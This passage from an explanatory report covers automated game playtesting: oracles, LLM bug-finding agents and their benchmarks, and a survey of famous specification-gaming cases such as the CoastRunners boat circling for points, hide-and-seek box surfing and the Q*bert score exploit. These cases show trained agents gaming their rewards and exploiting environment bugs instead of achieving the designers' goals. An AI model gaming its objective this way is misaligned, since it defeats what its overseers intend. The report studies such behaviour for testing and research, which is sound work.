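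The cause is a few lines of code. When a player presses a direction, the game calculates how fast the character is already moving in that direction, and allows it to accelerate until that part of its speed reaches the limit. It does not check the total speed. Suppose the limit is 10 and the character is already moving forward at 10. Pressing forward adds nothing. But if the player presses a direction 60 degrees to one side, the character's speed in that direction is only 5, so the game allows more acceleration. Adding 1 in the new direction gives a total speed of

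√(10² + 1² + 2 × 10 × 1 × cos 60°) = √111 ≈ 10.5,

which is over the limit. The player repeats this while jumping again as soon as the character lands, so that friction doesn't slow it down.

John Carmack, the lead programmer, called strafe jumping an "exploitable bug" in June 1999 and said that players' hard practice did not justify keeping it. He wanted characters to run and dodge like action-film heroes, not hop down corridors. But he tried a fix and disliked how it affected ordinary running. The published source code still contains a disabled alternative, with a comment that this is the "proper way" to avoid the bug but "feels bad". Many players also defended the technique.

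id Software's level designers built strafe jumping into their maps for *Quake III Arena*. On one map, a well-known jump lets a player reach a powerful gun in a little under 3 seconds, compared with 10 to 15 seconds by the normal route. *Quake Live*, a later browser version of the game, included official lessons in strafe jumping.

Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin contrast this with rocket jumping, in which a player fires a rocket at the ground and rides the blast. The designers had written the rules for the rocket's explosion deliberately but hadn't expected players to combine them in this way. In the previous section's grid, rocket jumping uses only intended events, while strafe jumping began as a defect that helps the player and later became a legitimate strategy, although its code had hardly changed.

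Other studios have treated similar techniques differently. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Old News* notes that Valve tried to stop players gaining speed by jumping repeatedly in its *Counter-Strike* games, while the makers of *Tribes* made a trick for sliding down hills an official feature from *Tribes 2* onwards. These examples don't show how often studios keep unplanned techniques, because people tend to remember the ones that survived.

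Tap-strafing in the shooter *Apex Legends* adds a complication for automated testing. Players use the technique to turn very sharply in mid-air by rapidly repeating the command to move forward. The studio, Respawn, once announced that it would remove tap-strafing, and PC Gamer's *Apex Legends developer explains why a fan-favourite movement trick has to die* reports that one of its designers worried about characters becoming ever more mobile. In January 2025, Respawn released a change aimed at automated movement, but it also affected players who tap-strafed by hand. After protests, the studio reversed the change within about a day and said its effects were wider than expected, according to Dexerto's *Apex Legends devs quickly revert tap strafing nerf amid wave of backlash*.

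Here the same turn could be acceptable or not depending on whether a person or a program pressed the buttons. A playtesting agent is always a program, so its success with such a move isn't enough for the studio to decide whether to allow it. The tester would also need to find out how difficult the move is for a person and how many players already rely on it.

The tester should record each decision the designers make, along with the game version it applies to. With RAID, an approved strategy can then go on the starting list, so later agents look for different ones. If the designers change the goalie again, they may need to remove the strategy from the list. A shot they approved at a 30% scoring rate could now go in twice as often, and no agent would earn a reward for showing them this while the shot was still listed.

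## What can confirm a defect without relying on the reward?

The hockey designers had a list of strategies to judge because the test software recorded how each agent scored. Many faults leave no such record. In one online role-playing game, a quest told players to defeat six enemies but sometimes moved on after five. Wang used this game to compare TITAN, the language-model tester, with professional human testers, who missed the bug. Wang suggests that the human testers sometimes moved on without noticing the wrong count, or defeated all six enemies and so never triggered the error.

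More exploration might help if the testers never triggered the bug, but if they triggered it and didn't notice, they needed a way to recognise that the game had gone wrong. Testers call this the test-oracle problem. An agent trained to finish quests would have the same difficulty, because it would collect its reward one enemy early and carry on.

Running more of the game's code doesn't solve the problem either. *Synergizing Code Coverage and Gameplay Intent* (Mu, Yoda and colleagues, 2025) describes SMART, a system for testing game updates. A language model reads the changed code and turns it into an ordered list of subgoals. A learning agent then earns reward for completing the subgoals and for running changed code it hasn't run before. In tests on *Overcooked*, a cooking game, and *Minecraft*, SMART covered over 94% of the branches (the alternative paths at each decision) in the changed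 code and completed 98% of the tasks.

Neither figure is a count of bugs. Mu and colleagues point out that running a line with a changed number doesn't show that the new number produces the play the designers wanted. The subgoals describe what should happen, but the model infers them from the updated code, so it may copy a programmer's mistake into them. In the paper's example of an onion pizza quest, one list of subgoals omits the onion and includes making sauce in a mixer, which the quest doesn't require. This may only be an error in the write-up, but a tester would have to catch an error like it.

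*Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues, 2022) lists five kinds of problem that oracles look for. Simple checks can flag possible cases of three of them: crashes, players getting stuck, and poor balance. Developers may have to define the other two, invalid game states and faults in graphics or sound, by hand. Wuji, the reinforcement-learning system mentioned earlier, covered every kind except graphics and sound faults. According to Luo and colleagues, its creators derived its oracles from 1,349 real bugs.

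### Writing down the rules

A developer can write down how the game should behave and have a program check every step of play against those rules. Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer tried this in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019) on three small grid games with four levels each. They planted 45 bugs across the 12 levels by removing, reordering or adding rules in the files that define the games.

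Their oracle uses a scenario graph, which shows the allowed steps in the game's story, such as picking up a key and then opening a door. If the player wins without the key while the door is still in place, the oracle reports a fault. The graph doesn't cover collisions, so the developer adds constraints, for instance that the character never overlaps a wall and dies only after touching fire.

In the example level with the coins, the constraint about walls would detect the character's first trip through the hole, whatever the tester's reward was. It would also detect the agent that shook inside a wall to earn movement reward. But it would detect nothing during the two minutes of coin collecting, because no unintended event occurs.

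Ariyurek and colleagues paired the oracle with two kinds of agent. The synthetic agents followed every path through the scenario graph, sometimes with one extra action, such as attacking the key or walking into a wall. The researchers added only one at a time so that a crash from one action wouldn't hide a bug that another would reveal. The human-like agents pursued goals a program had inferred from 427 recordings of 15 people testing the games. For each level, the program learned from a person's recordings of the other three levels, so the agents weren't just replaying recorded moves.

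Both kinds of agent earned reward for their checks, so they could have kept collecting it by walking into the same wall over and over. To prevent this, the researchers recorded what each agent had already tried and stopped the reward after a set number of repetitions.

As a group, the 15 people found all the bugs in the second game and 90% in each of the others. The best agents found every bug in the first game, which was the simplest. The best group of human-like agents trailed the people by about 10 percentage points in the second game and by more in the third. But most of the people individually did worse than the synthetic agent, so much of the group's advantage came from its members testing in different ways. Synthetic agents found more bugs in every game than agents that followed the graph without extra actions.

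The study describes recording the people's moves, not collecting written bug reports from them, so the human scores probably count the bugs that people triggered, whether or not they noticed them. This makes the comparison of exploration fair, but it means the people benefit from the same automatic oracle.

Written rules catch only the faults someone thought to describe, and these rules exclude visual glitches by design. Rules are also easier to write for a grid, where a character is either in a wall's square or not. In a 3D game, a hand or sword may overlap a wall slightly in normal play, so the developer has to decide how much overlap counts as a fault. Rules also need updating. A rule that no character may exceed the normal running speed would flag every strafe jump in *Quake III Arena*, even on maps built for strafe jumping.

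*GameGen-Verifier* (2026) describes a newer approach, a tool that checks the rules of games written by language models. It breaks a game's specification into separate points. For each point, it sets the running game to a state where it can check that point, so it doesn't have to play through the game to reach it. Because the tool skips normal play, a tester should make sure that a player could reach any state in which it reports a fault.

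### Measuring the fault

Some faults can be measured directly. If a game takes too long to draw its pictures, play becomes jerky, and a tester can time this without a theory of how the game should work. Tufano and colleagues' system, RELINE, goes a step further and includes the measurement in the reward. At each step, its agent receives

r = r_game + r_perf,

where r_game rewards playing well and r_perf rewards finding slow spots.

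The researchers first tried RELINE on two simple games. In a version of *Ms. Pac-Man*, they marked four places as performance bugs and gave the agent 50 points for its first visit to each one in an episode. After training, RELINE's agents visited all four in an average of 879 out of 1,000 episodes, compared with 25 for agents trained only to play and 1 for agents that acted at random. The slowdowns were imaginary, because the researchers saved training time by assuming that an agent would detect one whenever it entered a marked place. The experiment shows that the reward can steer an agent towards slow spots, but it doesn't test how slowdowns are measured.

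For a real test, they used *SuperTuxKart*, an open-source racing game. An agent trained only to race supplied 48,825 measurements of the time needed to draw four frames. The researchers took the mean plus five standard deviations as the limit for normal play, and added an allowance for the extra load on the computer during training. The final limit was 18.36 milliseconds. The performance reward was

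r_perf = 10 if |x| ≤ 20 and T > 18.36, otherwise 0,

where x is the kart's distance from the centre of the track and T is the drawing time in milliseconds. The condition on x kept the agent near places where people would drive.

Over 1,000 further episodes, RELINE found 173 slow points, while the agent trained only to race found 33. A point counted as slow if it exceeded the limit on more than half of the agent's visits. An agent acting at random found 90, all near the starting line because it couldn't drive any farther.

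A slow point on this list isn't necessarily a defect. Four frames in 18.36 milliseconds is about 218 frames per second, which is more than enough for any player. The researchers used a powerful server and the lowest graphics settings, so the same places could be much slower on an ordinary computer, or the problem might not appear there. A developer still has to decide whether each place is slow enough to count as a defect.

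### When the measurement is also the reward

Using the measurement as a reward makes the agent look for slow spots instead of just passing some of them. It also gives the agent a reason to revisit spots it already knows. In *SuperTuxKart*, the agent could earn the reward again by returning to the same slow spot. The researchers suggest that this may be why many of RELINE's finds were near the start, where the agent found slow spots early in training.

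The bonus for finishing made this more rewarding, because it was ten times the performance reward collected during the race. A slow step gave 10 immediately and another 100 at the finish, while driving towards the finish gave at most 10 per step. Without discounting, an agent that was going to finish anyway could therefore get as much reward from one slow step as from 11 steps of driving with the maximum reward. The slow points also clustered near the end of the track. A good driver needed about 70 of the 90 seconds allowed, and the researchers think the agent may have spent the remaining time exploring there before it crossed the line.

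Rewarding the agent only once per place, as in *Ms. Pac-Man*, would remove its incentive to go back but wouldn't correct a measurement error. Training also used the graphics processor, which slowed drawing, so the researchers raised the limit. Without the higher limit, the agent could have earned reward for delays caused by its own training. The oracle would have confirmed this harness artifact as a defect, because it used the same clock as the reward.

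The researchers checked the timing separately by replaying one recorded race 300 times. The slow moments recurred in the same parts of the race, with a median correlation of 0.91 between runs. This is good evidence that the delays weren't random noise, but a delay that the test software caused at the same moment every time would produce the same result. A tester can rule that out by going to the same spot in the ordinary game and timing it with another tool.

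### A judge that reads the evidence

Rules and measurements are less useful for problems such as a character giving the player misleading directions. In these cases, a language model can describe what seems wrong, and somebody else can check the description. Buddy, the agent that Maniar and Banatt built at Riot Games, works this way. It plays *Dogwood*, a small role-playing game that Riot has not published, so its models can't have read a walkthrough during training.

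When Buddy runs into a problem, it files a ticket that states what it expected, what it observed and whether the problem prevents further play. The software adds the character's position, the quest state, the time and the latest screenshot. A developer can then accept that the event happened but disagree about what should have happened.

Maniar and Banatt created BugGym, the paired clean and planted-bug quests described earlier, to measure how well this works. Of the 48 planted bugs, 37 are functional and break the game's mechanics, progress or stored state. The other 11 are design concerns, such as a quest log that gives away a twist. Buddy's assignment names the starting location and the character who gives the quest, but Buddy cannot see the game's code or the list of planted bugs.

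A separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judges the tickets. It can read the code, the list of planted bugs and the full record of Buddy's play. A ticket needs evidence that the reported problem occurred, so the judge shouldn't accept it merely because a similar bug is on the list. The judge gives no credit for bugs it finds itself while reading the code.

Maniar and Banatt report four measures:

- Recall is the share of the 48 planted bugs that the agent reported.
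- Augmented precision is the share of all counted reports that the judge accepted, including reports of bugs that nobody had planted.
- The false-discovery rate is the share of all counted reports that the judge rejected as false.
- Extras are the different unplanned bugs that the agent found.

They ran Buddy with four models, for 96 trials each:

| Model playing the game | Reports | Recall | Augmented precision | False-discovery rate | Extras |
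|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 43.8% | 91.7% | 8.3% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74 | 54.2% | 95.9% | 2.7% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 64.6% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56 | 64.6% | 89.3% | 10.7% | 10 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, found 26 of the 48 planted bugs. The judge accepted 71 of its 74 reports, rejected 2 and could not decide on 1. The undecided report lowers precision but doesn't count as a false discovery, so precision and the false discovery rate don't add up to 100%.

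The models' ranking is less certain than it appears in the table because Luna and Sol had 30 minutes per trial while Astra and Argon had 45, and the models used different reasoning settings.

### How far to trust the scores

Even the best models missed 17 of the 48 planted bugs, so a quest may still be broken if Buddy files no ticket. The clean versions can also contain bugs that weren't planted, so the researchers don't know which cases are bug-free. They therefore don't report a false-positive rate, which is the share of bug-free cases that the agent wrongly reported.

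High precision also doesn't mean that every report describes a different bug. The researchers removed duplicates within a trial but not between trials. Each planted bug appears in only one of a model's 96 trials, so Astra's 31 planted bugs should account for about 31 of its 66 accepted reports. The other 35 would then describe 11 unplanned bugs, about three reports for each, and a developer would have to recognise the repeats.

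The scores leave out failures that came only from Buddy's tools, since these are harness artifacts and not faults in *Dogwood*. This is reasonable for measuring how well the agent finds game bugs, but it can make the tickets look more accurate than they would to a studio that received all of them. Suppose an agent files 80 tickets, of which 60 are correct, 10 are false and 10 describe tool failures. Without the tool failures, the precision is 60/70, or about 86%, but only 75% of all the tickets would lead a developer to a bug in the game. Maniar and Banatt do not report how many tickets they excluded.

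The judge can also make mistakes because it reads saved evidence without replaying the game. It might accept a convincing ticket about something nobody could reproduce, or fail to confirm a real bug that left little trace. It is the same model as one of the four players and comes from the same company as two others. This doesn't show that it was biased towards them, but the paper reports no comparison between its verdicts and those of human testers.

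For the planted bugs, the judge has an answer key, which a studio's judge would lack. One of the researchers' examples of a balance problem is an item that drops 0.5% of the time instead of the intended 50%. The code shows the 0.5%, but it may not show what the designers wanted. In an ordinary project, the judge would have to find that out from a design document or from the designers, as with the hockey strategies. The extras are closer to real use because nobody had described those bugs in advance.

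Planted bugs can also help estimate roughly how many faults remain. If Astra found unplanned bugs at the same rate as planted ones, the 11 it found would imply a total of about 17 (11/0.646), with about 6 still undiscovered. Maniar and Banatt don't make this estimate, and the assumption of equal rates is doubtful. An unplanned bug in a shared part of the map can turn up in many trials, while a planted one has only one chance to be found. On the other hand, the people who built the game have already missed the remaining unplanned bugs, so those bugs may be harder to spot.

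BugGym covers one small game, and the people who built the agent also chose the bugs. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026), an independent benchmark, gives some idea of how much this may matter. A team of language-model agents built its 30 games, and three professional testers confirmed 124 bugs in them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 of these, or 48.39%. The games and the testing software differ from Riot's, and the model is older than those in BugGym, so the gap between the two benchmarks' results doesn't show that either is harder.

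The GBQA figure may even overstate how well agents find bugs. The candidate bugs came from reports that a testing agent filed while the games were being built, so the list would omit any bug that no agent noticed. Jiang and colleagues also focus on recall because people can easily filter out false reports, but that might be harder for a small studio with few testers.

### Bugs from commercial games

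The TITAN study used faults that developers had already reported in two commercial online games. These are more realistic than planted bugs, but the sample is biased towards bugs that somebody was able to find. TITAN was not told about the faults and had to discover them while carrying out 20 ordinary game tasks.

TITAN's oracles check for crashes, stalled tasks and actions that take much longer than usual. After 20 actions without progress, the language model reviews what it has tried and either suggests another approach or reports a possible bug. TITAN found 15 bugs. Two of the paper's tables give different counts for the other testers, with 9 or 7 bugs for a version of Wuji that the researchers rebuilt, 7 or 10 for a simpler language-model agent, and 5 or 3 for the human testers. TITAN found the most bugs by either count, but the size of its lead is unclear.

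Eleven of the 15 bugs TITAN found were crashes, which hardly need an oracle to detect. Every method that reached a crash also detected it, so for crashes the comparison mainly measures how well each method explores. Only two of TITAN's bugs were logic bugs, and no other tester found any. The human testers completed every task but found the fewest bugs, which shows that finishing a quest can reveal little about faults along the way.

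TITAN's false-alarm rate was 30%, compared with false-discovery rates of 0% to 10.7% in BugGym. Most of TITAN's false alarms came from errors in the software that simplifies the game's state for the language model, for instance by turning a health value into "high", "medium" or "low". Many of these might count as tool failures in BugGym, which would remove them from the score, so the difference in rates doesn't show that Buddy is three times as reliable.

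### Following an instruction instead of a reward

Buddy and TITAN follow the tester's instructions and aren't trained on a reward for the game under test, so they cannot produce a reward artifact in the strict sense. SMART can, because its language model only helps to write the reward that a learning agent is trained to maximise.

An instruction can go wrong in similar ways, though. If a tester told Buddy to collect as many coins as possible in the example level, it could reasonably stand at the starting point until time ran out. The tester would learn little about the wall and would have to change the instruction. That change takes a minute, whereas Tufano and colleagues needed at least a week to try each new version of their reward. Maniar and Banatt could send Buddy down very different routes by asking it either to win through heroic conquest or to avoid unnecessary conflict.

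Language-model testers also make mistakes with no close equivalent in a reward. An agent may report a quest as broken because it can't solve a puzzle, or because it expects the game to follow the conventions of other games. Those expectations are also useful, since Buddy needs them to fill in the "expected" part of a ticket. GBQA's agent compares each result with what it expected, then tries to reproduce anything odd before reporting it. This should reduce false alarms, but the agent can still report repeatable behavior that the designers intended.

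A trained agent may also settle into one habit and miss the alternatives. In one of TITAN's games, players could use an item either from the inventory or with a button on the screen, and the button could freeze the game. The rebuilt Wuji always used the inventory, so it never triggered the bug. TITAN tried both methods. It also found a place where a missing file had left the walls and floor without collision data, so the character could fall out of the visible world.

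That find shows that an agent following instructions can discover missing collisions, but Buddy's design makes this less likely. Its tools walk the character to a chosen place, and its trouble with broken navigation meshes suggests that they usually follow the mesh. If so, Buddy, like a scripted bot, would have little reason to walk into a wall that looks solid. None of BugGym's seven bug categories covers missing collisions, so its recall figures provide almost no information about this kind of fault. An agent trained to reach the other side of a wall may still be the better choice for finding holes in it.

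## Which well-known cases of specification gaming depended on environment bugs?

Researchers have accidentally found many flaws in games and simulators when a program they trained to race, walk or hide succeeded in a way they had not thought of. Several of these cases are now standard examples of specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving what its designer wanted. Retellings often omit whether the behaviour depended on a bug, which is what a tester would most like to know.

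Whether a case counts as an environment bug depends on what went wrong. In some cases the code malfunctioned, for instance by letting one solid object pass through another. In others the code worked as written, but the programmers had chosen a bad rule. In one famous case the agent trained in a neural network's imitation of a game, and the imitation was wrong in places.

### How three collections treat bugs

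The oldest of the three main collections, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), contains 32 anecdotes selected from 90 that researchers had submitted. They come from evolutionary computation, where a program evolves a set of candidate solutions instead of training a single agent. The program scores each candidate with a fitness function, which serves as the reward, and makes the next set by copying the best candidates with random changes.

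One of Lehman and colleagues' four categories, "unintended debugging", covers searches that exposed unknown faults in software or hardware. A separate category covers fitness functions that did not match what the researchers wanted. They admit that such exploits often frustrate the experimenter but also value them as an efficient way to debug a simulator, which is close to a playtester's view.

In 1997, Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design the control program for a cable system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The algorithm almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These programs applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the values rolled over to zero and the simulator calculated no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. The experiment led to early ideas about using evolution to search for software bugs.

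The category also includes a bug that nobody exploited. After researchers modified a robot simulator, the main motor of a simulated arm stopped working. The search took five times as long, and the arm reached distant targets by whipping its elbow round so that its momentum turned the whole robot. The bug made the task harder, like a spot on a game map where the character gets stuck. The researchers discovered it when they looked into the delay.

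Lehman and colleagues classify some simulator faults as badly specified fitness. In one anecdote, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put every atom at the same point in space, which the physicists' model did not rule out. A tester could reasonably report this as a fault in the model.

Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compiled a running list of cases from several earlier lists. Her post *Specification gaming examples in AI* limits the list to behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. By 2020 it had around 60 entries, according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). That paper counts exploits of simulator bugs as one class of specification gaming, because it treats the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. In one of its examples, a simulated robot that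 was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Dharna and colleagues instead separate flawed rewards from weaknesses in the environment, mainly by what the researchers would have to fix. They classify shield farming and flower watching as reward flaws, and *StarCraft II* agents leaving the controlled area as an environment weakness. They also say the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task.

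We can't use these cases to estimate how often specification gaming depends on a bug. Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection, and Krakovna's list grows through contributions, so both depend on which stories people found worth telling.

### A boat that never finished its race

In *CoastRunners*, players race boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along the route. The game does not directly reward progress, but most people understand that they are supposed to finish, preferably ahead of the other players.

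OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on this game, with the score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues say that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting the targets, but according to OpenAI's first-hand account, those points were part of the game. Circling would have been a pure reward artifact if the researchers had added the points themselves. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a good score would reflect a good race, so they used the score much as other researchers use a shaping reward, which may explain why Krakovna and colleagues later described it that way.

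This behaviour does not require a bug in the code. The targets came back, and hitting them earned points under the game's rules. The behaviour therefore earns points without achieving the game's informal goal of finishing first. The *NetHack* agents that killed monsters near the entrance similarly earned points without achieving that game's informal goal.

Whether circling the lagoon scores more than racing depends on how long a session lasts. If a complete race is worth 1,000 points and each 10-second circle knocks over three 20-point targets, circling earns 6 points per second and overtakes the race after about 167 seconds. If the session ended after two minutes, an agent that could finish the course in that time would score more by racing. A tester should therefore check whether the game or the harness sets the time limit.

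OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations, asking people to evaluate the agent's play, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but it describes no repair to the game itself. These methods would change what the agent tries to do, but players could still go to the lagoon for points. If the studio ranked players by score, a tester should report the returning targets as a scoring defect. If only the finishing order mattered, the designers might reasonably leave them alone.

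### Hiding, surfing and missing ramps

Hide-and-seek is harder to classify because the agents exploited several features of one simulated world. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained a team of hiders and a team of seekers in a space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place.

A round lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The reward included no term for boxes or ramps.

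The researchers built early versions of this world without a boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Packt Hub's summary of the research describes hiders running off with a box, and only in rare cases. Either way, the hiders satisfied the reward, since the seekers could not see them.

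Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers repaired both the world and the reward, adding walls and a penalty of 10 for agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square. How often such a penalty applies matters more than its size. If it applies at every step, a hidden agent outside the square receives −9 instead of +1, so leaving is never worthwhile. If it applied only once, five steps of being hidden instead of seen would offset it, because each step improves the reward by 2.

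A tester would report the missing edge even if the penalty kept every agent inside, since only the new walls would stop a human player from running away.

The surprise people remember best came much later. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders then dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last development. But after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it, and riding it across the floor to the shelter.

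This "box surfing" worked because the movement action applies a force to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground. If the agent stands on a box and grabs it, the same force moves both of them. A real person walking on top of a box would push it backwards while moving forwards, but in the simulation the force comes from outside the agent and the box.

Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues' explanation suggests that the problem was instead the movement rule, which the physics engine seems to have followed correctly. The mistake resembles the one behind strafe jumping in *Quake III Arena*, where the code also worked as written but produced movement nobody had planned.

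Baker and colleagues also treated box surfing a little like a technique that game designers keep. Their paper lists it among the agents' unwanted exploits, but also counts it as one of six stages in the development of strategy. The hiders responded to surfing by learning to lock all the boxes before building a shelter. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. A game studio would consider a character that can move itself without touching the ground a defect that helps the player, unless the designers decided that they liked the result.

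The hiders learned to push a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by driving it into a corner of the play area at just the right angle. This was their most convincing bug because a solid ramp should not pass through a solid wall, so a tester could report it without knowing anything about the reward. The fault might lie in the physics engine or in how the researchers had set up the objects, and a programmer would need a recording of the push to find out which.

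The results of the rounds would not have revealed this bug. Hiders could also legitimately keep the ramps from the seekers by locking them at the edge, so they could win the same way without it. To find the bug, someone had to watch what happened to the ramp or have a program check whether every object was still inside the walls.

OpenAI said in its announcement of the work that the team had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Baker and colleagues leave it to future research to find ways of generating environments without such exploits.

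### Walking up walls and shaking across the floor

The video game *NERO*, released in 2005, provides the strongest case for calling specification gaming accidental playtesting. Its robots evolve while a person plays, and players can place walls around them to teach them to get around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that let them walk up the walls. A little-known bug in Torque, the game engine, made this possible.

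After the developers closed the loophole, the robots learned to walk round the wall, which is the result a tester hopes for after repairing a suspected fault and retraining. This is an anecdote, not a controlled experiment, but the robots' behaviour before and after the repair fits the explanation. The robots had also achieved the immediate goal of getting past the wall, and any player would have noticed how they did it, so this was plainly a defect in an unfinished game.

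In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, a robot's body determined how accurately the simulator calculated its physics. Cheney's team was evolving soft robots, made of small cells, to travel across the ground. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how small its time steps needed to be. It used small steps for robots with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and larger steps for robots with few.

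The evolutionary algorithm produced creatures with very few cells, and their motion worked like this:

1. The small body caused the simulator to choose a large time step.
2. During that step, the creature's lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision.
3. The physics engine corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upwards.
4. The push added energy that the creature had not supplied, so it bounced, sank in again and vibrated across the floor.

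The helicopters that fell through the ground in *Battlefield 2042* had a similar problem, but the testers had chosen to run that game faster, whereas evolution could make the physics less accurate here by changing the creature's body. A playtester might check for this problem in any game that simplifies its calculations for small, distant or slow objects, because an agent may be able to become small, distant or slow enough to trigger the simpler calculations.

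The rule for choosing the time step worked as written, but it made the collision code give physically wrong results. Cheney's team responded by increasing the damping when a creature touched the ground, raising the minimum size, and adjusting the calculation of the time step. The last change deals most directly with the cause. The minimum size only prevents evolution from producing the bodies known to cause trouble, and the fault would remain for anything else of that size. Because the team made several changes, the anecdote does not show which were necessary.

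The creatures traveled across the ground, so in a narrow sense they achieved the goal. But their method would have been useless to anyone who wanted to build the robot, because real ground does not supply free energy.

### Nearly a million points in *Q\*bert*

*Q\*bert* is an arcade game in which the player hops between platforms while being chased by enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained neural networks to play its Atari version and seven other games. The algorithm began with one network, made 798 slightly altered copies, and let each copy play an episode. It then ranked the copies solely by game score and combined the top 50 into the next network.

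The networks found two odd ways to score. In the first, the character waits until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies. The character can keep doing this without finishing the level.

The published accounts differ on why the exploit works. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the character loses a life, but the points for killing the enemy are enough to earn another. Lehman and colleagues write that a known bug prevents the game from counting the jump as a lost life. This is odd, because Chrabaszcz and Hutter are also among Lehman's many co-authors.

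If the points earn back the lost life, the code works but the designers made the enemy worth too many points. If the game instead fails to subtract a life, the code is faulty. A tester could tell which happened by replaying the recording and watching the number of lives.

The trick also depended on the training set-up. The researchers let an episode continue after the character died so that the networks could learn strategies that extend over several lives. If each episode had ended with the first death, the network could not have gained anything by repeating the jump.

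The second method exploited what looks much more like a malfunction. After completing the first level, the character jumps around seemingly at random. The game does not advance to the next level, the platforms blink, and the score rises rapidly to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. Lehman and colleagues report that the previous record for such programs was around 24,000, and that even the original developers of *Q\*bert*, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

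The trained network did not reliably reproduce the bug. Of the three training runs reported for this method, one averaged 263,242 points in its final evaluation, and the others averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Even in the best run, 22 of the 30 evaluation episodes had low scores. Eight scores just under a million would account for almost the whole average. The episodes used the same network but began with different numbers of idle steps, so the bug seems to depend on precise timing or on where the enemies are.

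A tester who wanted to report the bug should therefore save the inputs from one of the successful episodes as well as the network. Atari research normally uses an emulator, so replaying those inputs on original hardware would also show whether the fault was in the game or in the emulator.

It is unclear how much the trick would help a human player. The game's score counter rolls over to zero after 99,999, which Lehman and colleagues say happened many times in these episodes. The total of nearly a million must therefore come from adding up the gains outside the visible counter. A player who stopped soon after a rollover could have a lower score on screen than someone who had played normally. The tester would still have two defects to report, a level that does not end and a counter that overflows.

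Whether the networks failed depends on why the researchers were using the game. Krakovna and colleagues note that an Atari benchmark tests how well an algorithm achieves the given objective, so for that purpose it does not matter whether the algorithm used a loophole. But an average score that depends on one rare bug is a poor guide to how well the same algorithm would do in another game.

### Monsters that never fired

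In the last case, the agent trained in a learned copy of *Doom* rather than in the game itself. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) tested whether the agent could then play the original, using a VizDoom task in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters.

The copy consisted of two neural networks. One compressed each picture into a short list of numbers. The other used the current list and the agent's action to predict the next list and whether the agent would die. A small third network, the controller, learned to survive by playing in the copy.

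In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in certain ways, which the real game does not allow. *Specification gaming examples in AI* includes this case and compares the ability to having superpowers.

The predicting network had learned from recorded play, so its predictions could be badly wrong in situations unlike those recordings. Rewarding the controller for survival encouraged it to reach such situations. The controller also received the predicting network's internal state as an input, which made it easier to find movements that disrupted the predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

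Part of the problem came from how the copy chose among possible futures. The network predicted several, with a probability for each, and a setting called temperature controlled how random the choice was. Suppose a new fireball has a 5% chance of appearing at some moment. A copy that always picks the most likely future will never show one, although a player in the real game would see one about once in every 20 such moments.

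This is roughly what happened when Ha and Schmidhuber set the temperature to 0.1. The monsters in the copy did not fire, whatever the agent did, and most episodes ended with the perfect score of 2,100. In the actual game, the same controllers did worse than a random agent, which averaged 210.

Raising the temperature made the copy less predictable and its faults harder to exploit, but with too much randomness the agent could not learn anything. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later paper on the same work, adds that fireballs in the copy may then move less predictably than in the original. Agents that did well at higher temperatures generally also did better at the normal setting.

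The most important test here is to return to the ordinary build. The researchers did this by running the trained agents 100 times in the actual environment for each temperature, which immediately exposed the false success. A tester would have no defect to report in *Doom*, and the closest category for the behaviour is a harness artifact. The failed predictions are still useful for improving the copy, since they show where it differs from the game.

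### The cases compared

In the table, "badly designed rule" means code that worked as written but allowed something its designers would not have wanted. This includes missing boundaries. "None" in the repair column means the accounts describe no change to the environment.

| Case | What earned reward | Kind of fault | Did it achieve the goal? | Repair | Should a tester report a game defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
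| *CoastRunners*: circling | Game score | Badly designed rule | High score, but no finish | None | If the score matters to players |
| Hide-and-seek: running away | Staying out of sight | Badly designed rule | Yes | Walls and a penalty | Yes |
| Hide-and-seek: box surfing | Seeing the hiders | Badly designed rule | Yes | None; the hiders adapted | Yes, unless the designers keep it |
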